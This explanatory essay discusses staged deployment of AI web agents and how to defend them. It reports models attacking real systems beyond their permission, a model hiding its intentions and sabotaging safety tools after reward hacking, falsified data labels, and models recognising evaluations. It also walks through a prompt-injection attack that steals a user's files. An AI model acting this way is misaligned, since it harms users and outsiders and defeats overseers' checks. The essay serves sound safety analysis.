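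Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and the customers' experience slowly gets worse while the dashboard improves. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human approval has the same effect, because it may correct some faults but also favours behaviour whose faults people systematically overlook. WebGPT's reward model learned from human preferences, so the objection applies to it directly.

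Trial and error also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory would have needed decades of large-scale testing to discover the harm. Wentworth also imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its inventor publishes the plans without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. A web agent could do slow damage of this kind, for example by introducing small errors into thousands of reference pages without attracting a complaint.

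One critic replied that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy between trial and error that works and trial and error that fails. Training on human approval fixes some problems and hides others. If safety requires passing some threshold, this training could still help developers reach it, and an early failure might lead them to a better method. Whether the training gets them far enough depends on how hard the problem is.

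Wentworth answered that cases in the middle are too rare to matter. Customers complain and engineers fix bugs whether or not safety researchers take part, so extra work on the same methods makes a difference only if ordinary commerce falls just short. This is also a problem for advocates of early exposure, because if companies are going to sell web agents anyway, most of the lessons will arrive without a deliberate programme to collect them. But Wentworth gave little support for his claim that the middle cases are rare. He also said that relying on trial and error to align AGI would fail with a probability close to 1, and his critic observed that somebody who believes this expects failure in almost every case and does not need the claim about the middle.

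In July 2026, an OpenAI model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered, while a limited number of staff were using it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited use. OpenAI concluded that this showed the value of iterative deployment. The episode shows that use can reveal failures that tests miss, but it doesn't resolve Wentworth's concern about failures that nobody notices in testing or in use. In the same month, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

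### Acting before the harm appears

Mowshowitz's main objection is that a company that waits until the harm it can observe justifies a response will inevitably respond too late, because AI progress is exponential even if it is as continuous as OpenAI believes. Suppose the potential damage from agents doubles every four months and a defence takes a year to build. A company that starts building when the damage becomes serious will finish when the damage is eight times as large.

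Mowshowitz also expects sudden changes. A new ability may both defeat an old safeguard and make failures more dangerous. OpenAI plans to rely on several layers of protection, but a model that gets past one may have the skills to get past the others. He would count the four layers behind a model's safety training as roughly one extra chance to stop it.

OpenAI partly answers this objection. Its statement says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, as negative effects begin to surface. A company that follows this policy can act before a disaster, but only if the early signs appear long enough in advance.

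Mowshowitz accepts much of OpenAI's policy. He thinks that for now, with proper precautions, releasing models helps on balance, and that iterative deployment can work very well if companies use it partly to find out when to stop. He thinks OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, since holding the model back let the company test those fears while it could still turn the system off. He would also allow more aggressive experiments when a company keeps control of its model and has better options if something goes wrong. Such control helps less with web agents, because withdrawing the model doesn't recall the messages an agent has already sent.

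### Systems near a threshold

Waiting for failures is hardest to defend when a system is close to being able to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a "critical" level of self-improvement, at which a model could carry out AI research without people. OpenAI plans to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards. One safety researcher asked what iterative deployment is supposed to look like just below that level. Looking for failures in the real world may be tolerable with a weak model, but the developer of a model that can almost improve itself unaided may have very little time to act on the first clear warning.

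The same researcher doubted that the warnings would be clear. Models are getting better at recognising tests, and developers have commercial reasons to train away any misbehaviour they see. The observed rate of misbehaviour could fall to zero, which would look like progress, while the cause remained.

The best reply is Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, doesn't believe in a single threshold, because AI has improved continuously and its skills reach human level at different times. He considers it highly unlikely that a treacherous model could hide its intentions perfectly at every stage, from doing an intern's tasks to managing teams, while still making mistakes at other things. He expects a series of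 growing accidents, so if people explain them all away, humanity will have missed many chances rather than one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on sudden progress. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Barak's post, they imagine testing a colleague, Bob, as a mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he'll do with an army. Even if his power grows gradually, there will be a first time when nobody can stop him from using it.

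Another participant stated the problem more precisely. Suppose AIs above capability level X can reliably hide hostile intentions, and AIs at a much higher level Y can take over. Developers can then study hostile AIs only below X, but their safeguards have to work all the way up to Y. Barak answers that the tendency to act covertly would change gradually from one model to the next, so developers would see it well before models reach Y. Early exposure helps with this danger only if he is right, or if safeguards developed below X keep working above it.

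In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested the model's behaviour and its own safeguards in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It was still learning by trial, but on a smaller scale before committing to the largest run. The company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

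### Evidence for harm now and harm later

To measure the harm live access causes now, researchers would need to count harmful side effects, weight them by severity and divide the total by the number of runs that could reach real sites. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models attacking real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one in 120 million, but the figure means little unless we know how many of those runs had live access, and a scan can miss kinds of harm it wasn't designed to find.

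The four cases are also better evidence about faulty isolation than about deliberate exposure. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The cases Anthropic reported in October are more relevant to planned access because they involved ordinary web tasks. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal, though the affected organisations are better placed to assess the damage.

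A claim about later systems needs a different test. Researchers could train two similar models on the same tasks, one using the live web and the other using stored pages, and compare how often each works around restrictions in a new setting. If the two behaved alike, Habryka's worry about training on the internet would be much less convincing.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) comes closest to such a test. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Bad habits learned in training can therefore spread well beyond the original task. But the model was learning to code, and training on a stored copy of the web with flawed scoring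 might teach the same habits. If so, moving training offline would protect other people's websites without making the model any more trustworthy.

Evidence about norms would have to come from what companies do. If developers learn caution from early experiments, we would expect them to restrict access when their own tests reveal a danger, before anyone outside the company is harmed, and to keep the restriction even when a competitor doesn't match it. If exposure makes them complacent, they will tend to act only after an incident and to relax once public attention fades. OpenAI and Anthropic both imposed their broadest restrictions after their models had already reached other people's systems.

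## The case for widening access in tested stages

A developer can also widen an agent's access in steps, each depending on how the agent behaved with less. The agent might start with stored pages, move to live ones and then fill in forms for a few hundred volunteers, but it would have to pass a stated test before each step. People who favour this approach accept Hilton's claim that real use reveals things laboratory tests can't. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, as Nakano and colleagues proposed after building WebGPT, so that a system can be restricted before it causes harm.

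### GPT-2

OpenAI tried an early form of staged access with GPT-2, which only produced text. In February 2019 it said it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing. The company instead published a version with 117 million parameters, then one with 345 million in May and a larger one in August. Partners in AI and security studied the biggest versions privately, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

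OpenAI called this staged release, meaning that it released a family of models gradually and left time after each one to study its effects. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was already misusing the model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI planned to release the full model unless the smaller ones had bad consequences. This was the closest OpenAI came to setting a standard for the smaller models to pass.

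By that standard GPT-2 passed, since OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released. But people ran those versions on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them, so the company had to rely partly on experts' guesses about unobserved uses. The delay also became less useful in August, when two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, reproduced the model. Larger models had appeared by the time of the final release, but OpenAI completed its plan to give other developers an example of the whole process. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI considered the process worth repeating because it had helped the company anticipate malicious uses.

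Staging can work differently for a web agent than it did for GPT-2. OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 at each stage and could not recall a copy once someone had downloaded it. An agent's developer usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can keep the same model, allow one new kind of action at a time, and withdraw that permission within minutes.

### The dispute with Miles Brundage

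In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that made sense when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the objections of Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who was closely involved in the release. Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step, just as it now recommends with iterative deployment, and that no part of the decision depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

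OpenAI's announcements from 2019 mostly support him. They explain the delay by the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text produced in bulk, and they don't mention a leap to AGI. But OpenAI's later account has some basis, because the company was partly practising for more dangerous systems. In 2019 it called the decision an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right for that model, and expected AI researchers to need rules about publication eventually. OpenAI may also have softened the 2025 passage, since Mowshowitz quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

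Brundage was mainly worried about the burden of proof. He thought the statement treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company would keep releasing models. Under a staged approach, uncertainty counts against release. If nobody knows whether an agent will misuse payment forms, it doesn't get access to them yet.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar. Tested stages face the same difficulty, because ten thousand harmless bookings by one model are good evidence about its next few thousand, but much weaker evidence about a stronger model that the company substitutes halfway through.

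Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. He objected that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Testing before each stage partly addresses his objection, because it catches the failures the developer thought to look for. The first users at each stage will still encounter failures the developer didn't look for, and so will third parties who never volunteered.

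### Stages within a product

OpenAI released its web agent Operator in several steps. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), staff first tried to make the agent misbehave without any safeguards, under instructions to step in before it did real harm. OpenAI then added some safeguards and invited outside testers from twenty countries. It advised them to avoid harmful tasks on the live web, so in some cases the testers built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the testers' findings may therefore not capture the worst that could happen.

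In January 2025 OpenAI gave a small group of users access to the model. In March it let selected software developers use the model outside a browser as well, although the model completed only 38.1% of tasks in a standard test of computer use. OpenAI recommended that a person oversee such work, so in effect it allowed wider access in exchange for closer supervision.

Before the January release, OpenAI had also run the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were possibly severe or hard to undo, including a reminder to take medicine with the wrong date. OpenAI relied on restrictions in the product to reduce the harm from such errors:

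- The agent refuses some tasks altogether, such as bank transactions and trading stocks.
- It cannot open websites that OpenAI has blocked because they could help with prohibited activities.
- On sensitive sites such as email services, it pauses if the user stops watching.
- It asks the user to take over when a site needs a password or payment details, as OpenAI explained at the launch.
- It asks for approval before it completes a purchase or sends an email.

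These restrictions divide a single task into stages, and the user decides whether the agent may take the last step. OpenAI tested the approvals on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for approval in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI repeated the test later that year when it put a newer model into Operator. Repeating the test is a sensible response to Trager's objection because it checks whether the new model asks for approval as reliably as the old one did.

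OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but they protect outsiders less well than users. According to Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the agent's instructions told it to ask before the final step of a task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a basket. An agent following this rule could hold a restaurant table by selecting a time before it asks the user to confirm.

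OpenAI published a pass mark only for catastrophic risks. Its rules allowed the release of a model rated medium or lower for these risks once safeguards were in place. Operator's rating for autonomy was low, partly because it read text from screenshots and often miscopied long strings of characters, such as the access keys that programs use. It registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts, but it failed at tasks that needed code. A developer could make that result obsolete by giving the model a better way to copy text. OpenAI aimed for a low rate of ordinary mistakes but gave no limit, so we can't tell whether 13 errors in 100 tasks counted as a pass.

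### Danger before public release

Operator was tested to prepare it for public release in January 2025. That same month, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that such tests come too late to prevent some serious harms. METR pointed out that testing a product just before sale makes sense when most of the danger is to the customer, as with cars and toys. A powerful AI model can also harm the public while it is still inside the company.

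Thieves might steal the model, or employees might secretly misuse it. Agents working inside the company might pursue unintended goals, sabotage research or copy themselves to outside machines, and this could begin during training. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which governments require people to secure long before anyone uses them.

METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It wants them to forecast what a future model will be able to do, too, so that they don't build one they can't handle. Early decisions are also harder to reverse. A company can withdraw a model from its customers or staff, but thieves can try to steal a trained model for as long as the company keeps it.

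For web agents, this means the stages have to begin with training. A developer could start with stored pages and test the model before connecting it to live ones. Training keeps changing the model, so a test result from the first week may no longer hold in the fourth, and the developer would have to repeat the test as training continued.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the kind of event METR had in mind. An unreleased model that OpenAI has not named played a key role, and the company didn't know about the attack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has since deactivated the model, so a test just before public release would never have examined it. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards then on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, judging by tests it ran afterwards. The models did the damage at an earlier stage, before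 OpenAI applied its stronger protections.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI moved some of its checks earlier for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block the model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Software monitored every run in which Astra used tools and could alert people who had the power to stop it.

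Public access also came in steps. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. Even this short delay annoyed customers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

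*Path to Astra* doesn't specify any result that the first testers had to achieve before OpenAI would let others use the advanced features. These steps were therefore more like a queue than a series of tests, although OpenAI had tested extensively beforehand.

Part of that testing used simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and OpenAI wrote ambiguous instructions to provoke mistakes. Astra caused harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data, in 3.4% of cases, and in 3.0% with the confirmation rules that customers get by default. The same rules cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 18.8% to 8.0%. The rules did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which happened in slightly over 4% of cases with or without them.

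Another test recreated part of the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack. The models had to solve extremely hard hacking problems, and OpenAI planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time at maximum effort. OpenAI gives the figure as 48% in its launch announcement. Astra never attacked the target, but OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't prove Astra would respect every limit in the real world.

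Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, support that caution. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior.

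### What a passed test proves

Even a perfect result shows only that failures are probably rarer than some rate. Consider an agent that completes 3,000 independent sessions, each a separate task, without a single failure. If the chance of failure in one session is p, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

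(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities. If the company then runs a million sessions a day, a 0.1% failure rate would produce 1,000 failures daily.

A given failure rate may be acceptable if a failure means a wrong pizza order, but not if it means a break-in at a hospital. To bring the upper bound on failures down to one a day across a million daily sessions, the developer would need about three million clean sessions. A pilot with 10,000 sessions a day would take 300 days to reach that number, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

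The formula also gives a reason to expand slowly. If a stage is ten times as large as the clean test before it, the upper bound allows about 30 failures in the new stage, whether the test had 300 sessions or 300,000. A developer that goes from 3,000 sessions to 30,000 risks far fewer failures than one that goes straight to a million. If the larger stage is also clean, it supports further expansion, as long as the model stays the same.

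Small tests can miss rare misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have missed this about 84% of the time.

When a test does find failures, it gives an estimate of how often they happen. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra producing the final turn of each and another model simulating the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks, or 0.063%. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags daily. OpenAI considers the result more useful for judging risks inside the company than for measuring safety among customers, whose work is different.

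### Why agents strain the assumptions

The bound of 0.1% is valid only if the sessions are independent, the test has the same mix of tasks as real use, and somebody detects every failure.

Web agents often break the first assumption because copies of the same model share its weaknesses. If a large ticket seller redesigns its checkout page, thousands of sessions may go wrong in the same way at once. Test sessions may also be related. If the 3,000 sessions were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent either always passed or always failed a given task, the developer would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%. Agents may also influence one another, as OpenAI's did when they communicated during the July tests.

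The mix of tasks changes once more people have access, as it did with GPT-3. A popular agent will attract inventive users and people who want to exploit it. Real tasks may also be longer. Suppose each of the 3,000 clean sessions had 20 actions and every action carried the same risk. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.005% per action, and at that rate about 5% of 1,000-action runs would fail. After pausing its long-running model in July, OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when they match the tasks and run lengths of real deployment.

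A new stage also allows actions that the agent couldn't take before. However many sessions an agent has spent only reading pages, they don't show whether it would send a form to the wrong city office. The developer has to test form-filling on mock sites first, so the decision to widen access always rests partly on simulations. This is a problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a simulation. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

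The bound is weaker if reviewers miss failures. If they notice half of them, 3,000 apparently clean sessions are compatible with a failure rate of 0.2%. If they notice one in ten, the rate could be 1%, or 10,000 failures a day at a million sessions a day. Reviewers may find harm to outsiders especially hard to notice, because a session in which the agent filed a duplicate complaint can look like a success in the developer's records.

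Detection can also get worse as models improve. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in its replayed coding tasks by examining the model's written reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. On these tasks, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. Astra probably behaved better, because it also did better in tests scored on its actions, such as the one with the planted target. But some of the difference may come from failures the monitor missed.

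## Can agents withstand hostile web pages?

The 3/n bound on failures holds only when they happen by chance, and attackers cause them deliberately. Someone who finds one sentence that misleads an agent can put it on a thousand pages. An agent that has completed 3,000 bookings without a mistake may therefore fail on the first page written to hijack it. These attacks are usually prompt injections. No developer has found a complete defence against them, although the agents of 2026 resist them much better than those of 2025 did.

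### One stream of text

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website can build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a search term, the database can carry it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

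Language models have no separate channel of this kind. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything a model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page are all part of that sequence. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user's words more weight, but the labels are also in the sequence, and training makes the model likely to follow them without guaranteeing it.

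A developer cannot tell the agent to ignore every instruction on a page, because it needs to follow some of them to complete its task. It may have to enter the number of guests on a booking form, for example, or a postcode at checkout. The agent therefore has to judge what each instruction is for and follow only those that serve the user's request.

### From a planted sentence to a leaked file

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the reviews of three restaurants and book the best one. The agent is logged in to the user's email and cloud storage. An attacker has posted a review that includes text intended for the agent, perhaps in white letters on a white background so that people don't notice it. The harness fetches the page and adds all of it to the model's input.

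If the attack works, the model treats the planted text as part of its task and writes a command to open a file in the user's storage. The harness runs the command because the user has given the agent that access. The file's contents then enter the model's input, and another command sends them out in an email, a form or a web address the agent composes. The agent may then book the table as usual, so the task looks successful to the user.

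An unwanted purchase takes fewer steps, since the attacker doesn't need to get any information back. The planted text only has to get the model to add a second item to the order or buy from a different seller, and the shop charges the card on file. An approval prompt prevents this if the user reads the order before approving it.

Developers' own tests have produced stranger results. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which an email posing as a security notice led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked the agent built into Atlas, the company's web browser, for an out-of-office reply. An email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

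### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison argues that an agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The restaurant agent has all three. If the agent weren't logged in to the user's storage, the attacker who planted the review would have nothing to steal. If it could open the file but couldn't send anything out, the attacker might still spoil its choice of restaurant but wouldn't receive the file.

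It is often hard to stop an agent from leaking data. Willison points out that an agent can send data out by loading an image from an attacker's server, or by showing the user a link to click. An email account is especially risky because it holds private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail. Users can also give an agent all three abilities by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that had all three by itself. It could read public comments that an attacker had posted, open private projects, and publish changes that revealed their contents.

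Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The third item is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers purchases and deletions. If a task needs all three, Meta says a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should have another reliable way to check them. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details would need approval for each reservation, and could open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it had composed. A research assistant could visit any site and fill in forms, as long as its browser had none of the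 user's logins.

An agent's permissions may change during a task. For example, an agent could browse freely at first and then lose its outside connection before it opens a company's internal files. It has to lose the connection first because text planted on a web page stays in the model's input after the agent leaves the page.

Meta admits that the rule is hard to apply to background work, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective, and Muse and Dots do much of their work in the background. The rule also protects users better than it protects third parties. The research assistant follows the rule, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant send spam through a stranger's contact form. Meta says the rule isn't enough to prevent spam or the agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading the warning.

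Agents also weaken the same-origin policy, a protection browsers have had since 1995. The policy prevents one website from reading another's data, so a recipe site can't read a bank balance in the next tab. An agent that works across tabs may be able to read both. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents early in 2026. In four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

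### Anthropic's measurements

In August 2025 Anthropic offered 1,000 paying users a trial of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model work in the user's browser. Before the trial, Anthropic tested 123 attacks, covering 29 scenarios, on a version that acted without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. Anthropic then improved the agent's standing instructions, blocked some kinds of site, such as financial services, and began testing software that detects suspicious instructions. The success rate fell to 11.2%. For four types of attack specific to browsers, such as those using invisible form fields, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

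Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. The extension normally asked users in the trial before it bought, published or shared anything sensitive, a safeguard that the test left out.

By November Anthropic was using a tougher test, which gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and let it adapt by combining techniques known to work. Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 8.0% of the individual attacks it encountered, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. If all 100 attempts reached the model, a rate of 1.4% would mean more than one success per environment on average, although the successes might be concentrated in a few environments. Anthropic said that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

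The 1.4% failure rate also depended on the quality of the attacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company retired its original test because its newest models no longer failed it. The replacement used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are hired to find a system's weaknesses before criminals do. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed against these attacks 16.7% of the time. That is about twelve times the earlier rate for almost the same defence, though Anthropic had also changed some of the model's settings.

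Newer models did much better on the harder test. Of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, 3.8% succeeded without added safeguards and none succeeded with them. Claude Fable 5 still failed 0.3% of the time with safeguards, and Anthropic checked these failures by hand and found that they involved only low-severity harm.

Reported attack success rates for Opus 4.8, the version before Opus 5, vary widely with the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, an attacker that adapted in real time succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments. Anthropic tells users that its safeguards reduce the rate for the same model to less than 0.08% in internal tests using known techniques. Both figures can be right because the safeguards help and the tests used different attackers.

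The rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, the 3/n formula implies that up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Real attackers won't choose at random, and they can keep looking for the vulnerable ones after the test is over.

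The kind of task makes a large difference too. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Public contests and the figures from OpenAI and Google

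Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. Contestants can revise an attack as often as they like, which makes the contests closer to real crime than a test with a fixed list of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one such contest, in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

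OpenAI and Anthropic now use attacks from such contests to compare models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks from early 2026 and estimated that 15 attempts would produce at least one success in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks predate Astra's release, so contestants hadn't designed them to defeat it.

Astra did better in OpenAI's own automated test, resisting 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for Sol. At a failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the Gray Swan test. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also used for the internal test, so Astra had already encountered similar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that Sol's failure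 rate in OpenAI's test is not the probability of a real breach.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), gives Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best result outside Anthropic, and 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI's figure for Sol was 27.0%, so the two companies can't have run exactly the same test, and the 2.0% for Opus 5 isn't directly comparable with the 8.5% for Astra.

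Google has published less that outsiders can compare. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes several layers of protection but gives no success rate, and VentureBeat found none in the launch materials for Gemini 3. However, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a Google system that continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the model.

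### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent falls for a hostile page 0.1% of the time, which is close to the best rates in these tests. If each page is an independent chance, the probability of at least one success in n pages is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each hostile page has a 0.1% chance of compromising the agent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 pages succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For 1,000 pages it is about 63%. To keep the risk over 100 pages below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the rate per page to about 0.01%.

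The assumption that attempts are independent is rough, but we can check it against published tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these results, and those for two later models, with what we would expect if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | First attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
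|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

In every row the measured risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one, so 9.5% may be too high for an individual user. But this variation helps an attacker with many targets, who can find an easy scenario and reuse the successful text against everyone whose agent handles it the same way.

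The risk also depends on how often agents read hostile pages. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is hostile and an agent reads 100 pages a day. It would take the agent 27 years, on average, to read 100 hostile pages. But a million such agents would read 10,000 hostile pages every day, and if 0.1% of the attacks worked, ten would succeed daily. An attacker targeting one person wouldn't have to wait for their agent to find a hostile page, since sending 100 hostile emails takes very little time.

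### Lowering the rate or closing the route

Training explains part of the improvement since 2025. Anthropic puts planted instructions into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. When a new attack works, the company adds it to the attacks it uses to train later models. OpenAI does something similar with attacks its automated attacker finds.

Filters can also help stop attacks. Some examine incoming pages and warn the model about suspicious text. Others compare the agent's next action with the user's request, so they can stop an attack without recognising the planted text. For example, if the user asked the agent to book a table, the filter can block an attempt to forward a tax return. This second kind helps less when the attacker wants something close to the original task. If the user asked for a kettle, an order for one from a dishonest seller may look normal.

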